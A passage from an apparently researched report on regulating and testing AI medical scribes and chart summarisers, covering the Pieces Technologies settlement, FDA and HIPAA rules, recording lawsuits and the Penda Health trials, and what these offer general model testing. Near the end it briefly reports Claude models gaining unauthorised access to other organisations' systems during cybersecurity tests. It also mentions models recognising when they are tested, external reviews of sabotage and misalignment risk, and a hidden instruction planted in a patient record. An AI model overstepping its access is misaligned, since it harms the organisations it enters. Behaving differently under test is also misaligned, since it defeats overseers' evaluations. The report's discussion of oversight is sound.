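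These proposals mostly concern medical devices, so they would not cover an ordinary scribe unless the government also changed the definition of a device. The commission recommends updating that definition. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that the commission also found limited understanding of the risks of self-declared Class I products, some of which may need more scrutiny before use. The commission wants contracts to divide responsibility between supplier and hospital, so that frontline staff do not carry all of it after a product goes live. Such contracts would help even with exempt scribes.

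The government has promised a separate response. England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) has begun looking into AI scribes in hospitals. In HSSIB's *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026), its interim chief executive, Rosie Benneyworth, calls scribes an example of technology that is accelerating before people fully understand its effects on patient safety.

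## The Texas settlement over a claimed hallucination rate, and US rules

NHS England tells hospitals to ask scribe suppliers for their error rates. A rate helps only if the buyer knows how the supplier calculated it, which was the issue in a Texas dispute. In September 2024, the Texas Attorney General announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarises hospital patients' records for staff. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000, and at least four major Texas hospitals were sending it patient data in real time.

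### One in 100,000 of what?

The state's investigators concluded that the company's accuracy figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals about the product's accuracy and safety. The investigators did not publish their own error rate, so outsiders can't tell how far off they thought the figures were.

The claim was also vague. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, Pieces advertised a "critical" hallucination rate of less than 0.001% and a "severe" hallucination rate of less than 1 in 100,000. These limits are identical, so a buyer can't tell from the numbers alone whether "critical" and "severe" mean different things.

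The figure as the state quotes it has no unit either. Summaries from Epic's tool averaged 60 facts each. If Pieces' summaries were about as long, one severe error per 100,000 facts would mean one in about 1,700 summaries. Pieces had announced that it had generated more than 5.4 million summaries. At the advertised limit, about 54 of them would contain a severe error if the rate was per summary, or about 3,200 if it was per fact.

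Accounts of the claim can also easily omit the word "severe". The HIPAA Journal's *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm* describes the claim as "an error rate of less than 1 per 100,000", which sounds as if nearly every summary were perfect. A product could meet the original claim and still make a minor error in every summary.

Pieces denies any wrongdoing. It told the HIPAA Journal that it had reported its hallucination rate accurately, using an independently developed system that classifies errors by severity. It also said that no industry-wide system exists for classifying hallucinations in inpatient summaries, and that the agreement does not mention the safety of its products.

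Both sides could be partly right. A company can apply its own definition correctly and still mislead a hospital that has never seen it. The lack of a common scale is a fair point, but it makes an unexplained figure harder to defend, because the buyer can't assume a standard meaning. When Fox and colleagues changed only the reviewer's instruction, the share of notes found to have an error rose from 28% to 97%.

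The settlement mostly requires Pieces to disclose information. If Pieces advertises an accuracy metric, it must define the metric and explain how it calculated the result. It must also tell customers what data and models it used in training, what the product is for, what the known or reasonably knowable risks are, and which misuses make errors more likely. The agreement runs for five years, though Pieces can ask the state to end it after one year. It includes no fine, and none of the terms listed here requires Pieces to run a new test.

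No court ruled on the state's accusation. Texas brought the case under its general law against deceptive trade practices rather than a rule about medical software, so the same approach could work against a misleading claim from any scribe vendor. But such a law applies only once a company has made a claim, so a vendor that publishes no error rate would not have to justify one.

### How many summaries a tester would have to read

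Suppose the true share of summaries with a severe error is p and the errors are independent. The chance of finding none in n summaries is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

The upper limit is therefore about 3/n. A tester who reads 3,000 summaries and finds no severe errors can say only that the rate is probably below 1 in 1,000, which is 100 times the advertised limit. To show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, the tester would have to read about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors.

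Reviewers also miss errors. If they catch only a share s of the severe ones, the number of summaries needed rises to 3 / (p × s). It rises further if they find any severe errors.

| Severe errors found | Summaries needed if reviewers catch all | If they catch half | If they catch a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 | 600,000 | 1.2 million |
| 1 | 474,000 | 949,000 | 1.9 million |
| 2 | 630,000 | 1.26 million | 2.5 million |

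The last column is pessimistic but plausible. In one vendor study that Fox and colleagues cite, unaided clinicians found errors in about a quarter as many notes as an automated reviewer did. Severe errors may be easier to notice, although a false diagnosis that fits the patient may not be.

Pieces had generated enough summaries for such a test, but reading 300,000 of them would take 50,000 hours, or about 28 years of full-time work, at ten minutes each, the time physicians in one study took to rate a summary. Checking every fact at the pace of the clinicians in the VeriFact study would take about 400 years.

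A cheaper method is to have an LLM judge screen all the summaries and have people check only those it flags. If the judge wrongly flagged 1% of the sound summaries, people would have to check about 3,000. The vendor would also have to plant severe errors in some summaries to measure how many the judge catches. If it caught all of 100 planted errors, then by the 3/n rule it might still miss up to 3% of similar ones, which hardly changes the number of summaries needed. However, planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones.

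The summaries would need to be a random sample from all the hospitals and come from a single version of the software, since an update can introduce new errors. Summaries of the same patient on successive days are not independent, so 300,000 of them would provide less evidence than the formula assumes.

The physicians in Taylor and colleagues' study reported a potentially serious error in 5.3% of scribe drafts, which is 5,300 times Pieces' figure of 1 in 100,000. They used a different product for a different task, so this does not refute Pieces' claim. But a vendor that reports a rate thousands of times lower than a published one should expect buyers to ask for the data.

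### When the FDA treats software as a device

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the US, but a 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, took several kinds of software out of its control. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which the agency issued on 6 January and replaced with a new version on 29 January, explains the exclusion for software that supports clinical decisions. Such software is not a device if it meets four conditions:

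1. It does not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings.
2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results and discharge summaries.
3. It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgment.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for its recommendations, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

The table applies the guidance to several kinds of product.

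| What the software does | FDA's position |
|---|---|
| Produces patient reports and summaries, such as discharge papers, for a clinician | Not a device if it meets all four conditions |
| Gives a clinician a list of treatment options | Not a device if it meets all four conditions |
| Gives one recommendation because only one is clinically appropriate | FDA does not intend to enforce device rules if the software meets the other conditions |
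| Summarises a radiologist's findings and suggests a diagnosis for review | The same |
| Analyses the scan itself | Device |
| Predicts a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours | Device |
| Gives recommendations to patients or caregivers | Device |

The leniency towards single recommendations is new. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that critics of the 2022 version had accused FDA of adding conditions that the law does not contain. Under the new policy, a tool that tells Mrs Keller's doctor to halve her ramipril would benefit only if no other choice were appropriate, but her doctor could also have stopped the drug. A developer can hardly know in advance, for every patient, whether there is only one appropriate choice.

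An ordinary scribe fits this part of the law poorly, because it writes down what happened and recommends nothing. None of the guidance's examples of non-device software is a scribe. The Cures Act separately excludes administrative software and electronic patient records, and a scribe's maker would probably rely on one of those exclusions. The exclusion for patient records, which FDA slides also list, does not cover software meant to analyse records for diagnosis or treatment. The result is close to the British position, which exempts a summary but may not exempt a suggested diagnosis.

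FDA's advice on the fourth condition comes closest to recommending tests. It recommends that developers describe in plain language how they validated the software, report the results of clinical studies, and identify groups of patients for whom performance is unknown or highly variable. It also recommends that the software alert users to missing or corrupted data. But the guidance is not binding, and it defines "should" as a suggestion. It sets no maximum hallucination rate and does not require anyone to measure the rate.

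The guidance does recognise that people rely too much on software, and warns that this "automation bias" can lead a clinician to follow wrong advice or to fail to act because nothing prompted them. The second error could occur if a summary omitted Mrs Keller's penicillin rash. Showing the source behind each statement helps to meet the fourth condition, but it would not reveal that omission.

Software that does count as a device faces stricter rules, but FDA has not settled how to test generative AI. MedTech Dive reported in September that no device on the market uses generative AI "in a regulated way". FDA traditionally tests a representative sample of a device's inputs and outputs. In an August discussion paper, it acknowledged that this might not work for generative AI because the range "may be too large for such testing to be practical" (quoted in RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework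 for regulating GenAI devices*, 2026). FDA (2026) suggested alternatives including benchmarking, clinical confirmation before a product reaches patients, and monitoring afterwards. The paper creates no duties, and comments on it closed on 19 October.

JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* reports that on 7 January the FDA withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software. The version of the decision-support guidance issued three weeks later still refers readers to an international document with the same title as the withdrawn guidance.

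### What record vendors must disclose and protect

A separate federal rule, HTI-1, covers companies that sell certified EHR systems. Since January 2025, it has required a vendor that supplies a predictive tool with its system to let users see a standard set of facts about the tool, including its purpose, its training data, uses to avoid, and how the developer checked its validity and fairness. The vendor must also analyse the tool's risks and publish a summary of how it manages them.

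The rule requires vendors to disclose tests but does not require them to carry out any particular test. For several items, including the results of testing on outside data, the vendor may state that the information is not available. The definition of a predictive tool is broad enough to cover a language model that helps with decisions, so it may cover a chart summary, but it is less clear whether it covers a scribe that only drafts a note. The EHR vendor also does not have to supply these facts for a product that the hospital buys from another company.

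In December 2025, the health department proposed removing these "model card" requirements as part of a wider cut in the rules for certified systems. Vendors must still comply unless a final rule removes the requirements. Hospitals would then have to get the same information through their contracts.

HIPAA applies to scribe and summary vendors as "business associates" because they handle protected health information for hospitals. A vendor must sign a contract that limits how it can use the data. It must also protect electronic records, analyse the risks to their confidentiality, integrity and availability, and re-evaluate its safeguards periodically. If it discovers a breach, it must report it to the hospital within 60 days.

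None of these duties explicitly requires a test for memorisation. The required risk analysis is broad enough to cover it, and a vendor that trains a model on identifiable notes would struggle to explain why it had never tried an attack like the one by Ronaghi and colleagues. A vendor that never looks for leaks is unlikely to discover one, so the duty to report breaches doesn't make up for the lack of a required test. In January 2025 the government proposed adding yearly penetration tests to the HIPAA security rule. An ordinary penetration test checks for ways into a computer system, so it could miss records that the model reveals to an authorised user.

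HIPAA also stops applying to notes once a hospital has properly de-identified them. A model trained only on such notes would fall outside these duties, even though Jiang and colleagues found that de-identified text still contains clues to the patient's identity.

None of these federal rules requires a vendor to measure how often a scribe or chart summariser hallucinates, or to test whether its model leaks records it was trained on.

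### Voluntary standards and duties to review

In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, published guidance on the responsible use of AI. It covers seven areas: governance, privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, reporting of safety events, assessment of risk and bias, and training. Hospitals would report safety events confidentially, which could help reveal errors that recur across many sites.

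The guidance is voluntary and does not set an acceptable error rate or a method for counting errors, so two hospitals could follow it and reach different conclusions about the same scribe. The guidance could still have considerable influence if hospitals write it into their contracts or if the Joint Commission later makes parts of it a condition of accreditation.

Some states go further and make clinicians responsible for review. Since September 2025, Texas has required practitioners who use AI for diagnosis, or for treatment recommendations based on a patient's record, to review all records created with AI and to tell patients that they use it. The duty is tied to diagnostic use, so it is unclear whether it covers an AI scribe that only drafts notes.

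California's rule, in force since January 2025, covers messages to patients rather than records. If a clinic uses generative AI to write to patients about clinical matters, the message must say so and explain how to reach a human. The clinic can leave out this notice if a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message. The exemption depends on reviewers catching errors, but in Biro and colleagues' simulation they often missed them. When that happens, a patient may receive a faulty message without knowing that AI wrote it.

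Neither law requires anyone to measure how many errors the review catches. *Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts* (Brady, 2026) reports that clinicians are responsible for errors in their notes regardless. Brady found no public malpractice cases tied to AI scribes by September, but quotes physician and lawyer Bill Satterwhite's warning that "that doesn't mean there are zero". A claim might also concern a wrong note that nobody realised an AI scribe had written.

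### Recorded visits and a disputed consent sentence

Most lawsuits over scribes so far concern the recording, not the accuracy of the note. The case against Sharp HealthCare, a hospital group in San Diego, involves both, according to de Marco's (2025) description of the complaint in *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent*.

The plaintiff, Jose Saucedo, says he learned from his medical notes that a scribe called Abridge had recorded his appointment in July 2025. He alleges that nobody told him about the recording or asked for his consent, although California law requires everyone in a confidential conversation to consent to being recorded. The notes nevertheless included a statement that patients "were advised" of the recording and "consented". He also alleges that Abridge inserted such statements automatically, that Abridge employees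 could review the audio, and that Sharp may have recorded more than 100,000 patients.

These are allegations, and Sharp has declined to comment on the case. The complaint also says the clinic apologised and acknowledged the recording. Saucedo's lawyers want the court to certify a class action, and ArcaMax reports that the suit cites damages of $5,000 per violation under state law. One violation for each of 100,000 patients would come to $500 million.

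If the allegation about the notes is true, the consent sentence was a hallucination. It might have come from the model or from a fixed template. A template would put the same false sentence into every such note, while a model might do so only now and then. Testers can check for both by scripting some visits in which nobody mentions the recording and others in which the patient refuses it, then searching the notes for any claim of consent. The test takes little work, and it matters because the false sentence would also be the hospital's evidence that it had followed the law.

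A patient who disputes such a sentence may not be able to get the recording. In *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*, Henry reports on a ruling of 7 August 2026 in Washington state. Gail Raphael had asked for the audio of a telehealth visit at which her doctor stopped treating her. The judge found that the clinic used the recording for an "administrative purpose", to help the doctor write the note, and that state law therefore exempts it from patients' right to see their health information.

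Unlike the claims against Sharp, this is a court's finding, but it comes from one trial court and interprets one state's law. The American Medical Association supported the clinic and argues that such recordings should also be protected from disclosure in lawsuits. Its comparison of the recordings to a doctor's handwritten jottings is reasonable for most purposes, but a recording is also the only complete evidence of what a patient said. According to Saucedo's complaint, his clinic told him that the file could stay on the vendor's servers for about a month before deletion. After that, nobody can check the note against the conversation, including an auditor who wants to study errors in real notes.

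Other patients have brought similar cases. Hughes reports on a proposed class action filed in April 2026 against Sutter Health and MemorialCare, two Californian groups that also use Abridge. *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office* (O'Brien, 2026) reports on a suit under Pennsylvania's wiretapping law. The complaint against Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio goes further and alleges that Abridge used recordings of children's visits to improve its products. The hospital strongly disputes the allegations, according to Van Alstin's *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model*. The complaint is about consent, but a vendor that trains a model on such recordings also needs to test whether the model can reveal them.

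A case from outside medicine may influence these suits. In August 2026, a federal judge in California dismissed some claims against Otter.ai, whose software had recorded the hospital meeting in Ontario, but let others proceed, including claims of real-time interception and eavesdropping by a third party. Mealey's *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs did not adequately support their claim of unauthorised computer access. The judge decided only that the remaining claims would be valid if the alleged facts were true, not that Otter broke the law.

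## What health-sector testing can offer general model testing

The rules for scribes and summarisers require little testing, but health researchers have their own ways to test how a tool performs in real use. Some of these would also suit general models, such as those behind Claude and ChatGPT. Examples already described are the matched patients and positive controls in the leakage studies, Fox and colleagues' published instructions to reviewers, and England's hazard logs. Other methods concern how people introduce a tool, grade and report its work, and learn of its failures.

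### Running a tool where nobody sees its output

In a silent trial, a model runs on real patients' data as it arrives, but clinicians don't see the output, so the model's mistakes cannot affect care. *The silent trial* describes such a trial of a model that predicts whether an infant's swollen kidney is obstructed. The model's AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.50, which is chance level. The new patients differed in age and in which kidney was affected, and the images came in a different format. After the researchers corrected these problems, the AUROC recovered to between 0.85 and 0.91 on two separate sets of patients.

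The developer of a general model could send copies of real requests to a new version while users still receive answers from the old one, and then have graders compare the two sets of answers. That would give an error rate for everyday use, which red-teaming cannot provide.

Silent testing works better for single answers than for agents. An agent running silently can order a blood test, but the order never reaches the laboratory, so no result comes back. The tester must then stop the run or invent a result.

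### From shadow mode to a randomised trial

Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, took one tool through nearly every stage of a careful rollout. AI Consult, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, reads the record during a visit and shows the clinician a green, yellow or red signal. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe the first three steps:

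1. In 2024, clinicians could ask an early version for feedback. Penda's quality team graded 100 randomly chosen cases and found no unsafe advice.
2. In January 2025, a new version began checking every visit automatically. Half the clinicians in each clinic, chosen at random, saw its alerts. For the rest it ran in shadow mode, recording the alerts it would have shown.
3. After a month, Penda began coaching the clinicians who had the tool, and the researchers compared the two groups' visits.
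4. From April to July 2025, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, ran a randomised trial that measured what happened to patients.

In the first month, shadow mode showed that clinicians who saw the red alerts left almost as many of the flagged problems unresolved as those who did not see them. Penda reviewed the alerts, found that most were sound, and concluded that clinicians were ignoring good advice, which testing the model alone would not have revealed.

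The trial of two scribes in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac and colleagues, 2025) began with randomisation. The table lists the main outcome of each of the three studies.

| Study | Participants | Main outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scribe trial | 238 physicians, with one of two scribes or neither | Time spent writing notes | 9.5% less with Nabla, no significant change with DAX Copilot |
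| Penda study, 2025 | 106 clinicians in 15 clinics | Errors that physicians found in visit records | 16% fewer diagnostic errors, 13% fewer treatment errors |
| Penda trial, 2026 | 103 clinicians in 16 clinics | Treatment failure within 14 days | 2.2% with the tool, 2.0% without, no significant difference |

The scribe trial measured accuracy only by asking the physicians, who had used the scribes in about 15,000 visits. They reported clinically significant inaccuracies "occasionally" and one mild adverse event. If 31% of the drafts from those visits contained an error, the rate Fox and colleagues found in newer products, about 4,700 were faulty. Because the trial assigned scribes to physicians at random, grading a few hundred signed notes from each group could have shown whether scribes make records more or less accurate.

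The two Penda studies show that a better record can be weak evidence of a better outcome. In the earlier study, the tool reduced treatment errors by 13%, or one fewer error for every 14 visits. This implies that the physicians found a treatment error in more than half of the visits without the tool. Yet in the later trial, only about one patient in fifty had a treatment failure.

That trial leaves open the possibility that the tool has a modest benefit, though a large one is unlikely. After Agweyu and colleagues adjusted for clinic and clinician, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with the tool, with an interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reversed the direction of the raw figures, probably because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic had 329 patients with the tool and only 24 without it.

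Most tests of general models measure only the quality of the answer, as the 2025 study did. Developers could also measure outcomes, and could get a large enough sample more easily than clinics can. Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate that detecting modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients, too many for their trial. A company with millions of users could randomly assign that many to two versions of a model within days. It would have difficulty finding out what happened to them afterwards, whereas Penda routinely phones its patients.

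### Blinded graders and grades of harm

In the 2025 study by Korom and colleagues, 108 physicians rated 5,666 visit records without knowing which clinicians had the AI tool, or that the study concerned AI. They found 13% fewer treatment errors with the tool. The study also used language models to grade the visits, and one of them, GPT-4.1, found 22% fewer. A developer who relied on GPT-4.1's grades alone would have reported a benefit about two-thirds larger than the physicians found.

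Blinding does not remove every bias. OpenAI funded the study, selected the physicians and took part in the analysis. The physicians also saw only the records, and the tool prompts clinicians to write fuller ones. History-taking errors fell the most, by 32%, but the physicians could easily have mistaken a better-written record for better care in this category.

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless et al., 2026) addresses this weakness with a study at two Nigerian clinics. Health workers drafted care plans and could revise them after feedback from a language model. On-site physicians examined and treated the same patients, and assessed the plans without knowing which were assisted. Laboratory tests for common conditions provided a further check. Testers of general models could likewise give graders their own access to the facts. For a coding agent, that means running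 the program as well as reading the agent's account of it.

Grading by severity matters because a single failure rate depends on where the tester draws the line. In the Penda trial, an expert panel graded the advice behind 1,000 red alerts:

| Panel's grade | Alerts |
|---|---|
| Definitely safe and appropriate | 494 |
| Mostly safe and appropriate | 424 |
| Neutral | 40 |
| Somewhat unsafe or inappropriate | 31 |
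| Unsafe and inappropriate | 11 |

The failure rate could be 1.1%, 4.2% or 8.2%, depending on which grades count as failures. Publishing results for all five grades lets readers decide which to count, which Pieces' customers could not do with its "severe hallucination rate". A general agent's failures also vary widely in severity, from giving up on a task to deleting someone's files, but a plain success rate counts them all the same. The panel graded only red alerts, so its figures don't show how often the tool stayed green when something was wrong.

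### Checklists for what a study must report

A reporting standard lists what a paper must include. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* explains that older AI checklists fit language models poorly because the same prompt can produce different answers and the training data may already include the test questions. TRIPOD-LLM is a reporting standard for language models, with items on data, prompts and code. DECIDE-AI covers the early use of decision-support tools in live care. *Beyond Time Saved* applies it to scribes, which also change during a rollout and need safety monitoring. For randomised trials, CONSORT-AI adds 11 items to the standard checklist (*Using Large Language Models to Assess the Consistency of Randomized Controlled Trials*).

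Researchers often omit items on the TRIPOD-LLM checklist. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* applied the checklist to studies of kidney medicine and found that many described their data incompletely, left out prompt details and did not share code. Of eight studies in *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers*, none printed its prompts in full and only one cited TRIPOD-LLM. However, *The Performance of DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3 in Complex Medical Scenarios* includes a completed checklist that shows where the paper covers each item.

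If AI companies filled in a common checklist for each new model, outsiders could compare their tests and see what each company had left out. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies do not make structured, standardised safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify. A checklist would help with that, but it would do less about her other complaint, that training may simply have taught models to do well on the published alignment benchmarks.

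### How many incident reports arrive

Manufacturers must report certain problems with medical devices to the FDA, and health workers can do so voluntarily. The reports go into a public database called MAUDE. According to *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device*, MAUDE received 5.1 million reports between 2015 and 2019, of which 215 (about one in 24,000) concerned products that are purely software.

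Reports about AI devices are also scarce. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined 691 devices and found 489 reports, all from 36 devices, covering 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. The other 655 devices may have worked well, or people may not have noticed their errors or traced them to the software. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* questions whether MAUDE can capture the kinds of problems AI causes.

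Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, looked for 903 AI devices in MAUDE and in a collection of European safety notices. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of the devices, and 22 of those appeared in neither source. Absence from these sources is therefore weak evidence that a device is safe. Scribes that regulators don't treat as devices fall outside this system.

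AI companies have an advantage here because they can search their own logs. On 30 July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. Staff came across these transcripts in August while preparing material for an outside evaluator. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

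The company found these incidents by searching its logs, without needing anyone to complain, but it ran the search itself and decided what counted as an incident. Health-sector rules would also require companies to report incidents to an outside body, using the same categories, so that someone could spot a failure recurring across several developers. Hospitals could use the same kind of search to scan their notes for invented diagnoses without waiting for a patient to recognise one.

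### Who checks a general model

A system card is a document describing a developer's tests of a new model. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, used the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by that model. METR also received evidence that the public could not see.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues for its conclusion in much the same way as the safety case for an English scribe. Its chapter on misalignment, meaning models acting on aims their developers did not intend, builds from numbered claims to an overall judgment of the risk. The claims express likelihood in phrases such as "very unlikely". The chapter also lists ways it could be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

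NHS England checks only that scribe suppliers' submissions are complete, whereas three outside researchers from METR reviewed the substance of Anthropic's report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither.

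In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published the same month, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access like an employee's. The first results appeared in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers could check less of METR's reasoning even though METR itself could see more than before.

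Agweyu and colleagues registered the Penda trial and published a protocol, so readers can compare the plan with the results. A developer could likewise register its tests and warning thresholds before running them, without revealing commercial secrets. METR is funded by donations, but its independence is limited because it could not do this work if companies stopped giving it access to their models and the tokens to run them.

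### Where the comparison breaks down

A clinical trial needs a main outcome, but a general model has no single purpose to base one on. Agweyu and colleagues found the choice hard even within primary care, because no measure of one disease captures the value of a tool that advises on all diseases. The practical solution is to test a particular use of the model. The Penda studies tested GPT-4o with specific prompts and alerts in certain clinics, so their results do not extend to GPT-4o as a coding assistant.

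Trials cannot measure catastrophic risks. A study of 9,000 patients that is too small to detect a difference in hospital admissions is also too small to measure the risk of a disaster that might happen once in a million uses. For those risks, testers need arguments and deliberate attacks.

Models also change faster than trials can be completed. The Penda trial enrolled its last patients in July 2025, and the journal accepted the paper in June 2026. Silent evaluations also take time, averaging 4.4 months among the hospital groups in *Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence*, which studied models that predict when patients will deteriorate. A developer could avoid much of the delay by running a silent comparison permanently and adding each new version to it. The graders and error definitions would have to stay the same. Health care is a poor example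 of this consistency, since only two groups in the review reported using the same measures before and after launch.

One reason to adopt silent trials is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. An invented scenario may contain clues that it is a test, but a silent trial uses a copy of a real request, and copying adds no clues. This advantage disappears once an agent has to act and the tester starts inventing replies to its actions.

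Copying all of the health sector's testing practices would also mean copying their gaps. In the benefit-risk study, manufacturers reported no safety assessment for 71.8% of the 691 devices and no bias assessment for 91.3%.

Health care has also borrowed automated attackers, like the one in DAS, from general model testing. These attackers find weaknesses that a trial would probably miss. The Penda studies, for example, followed ordinary visits, so they could not show what AI Consult would do if somebody hid an instruction in a patient's record.
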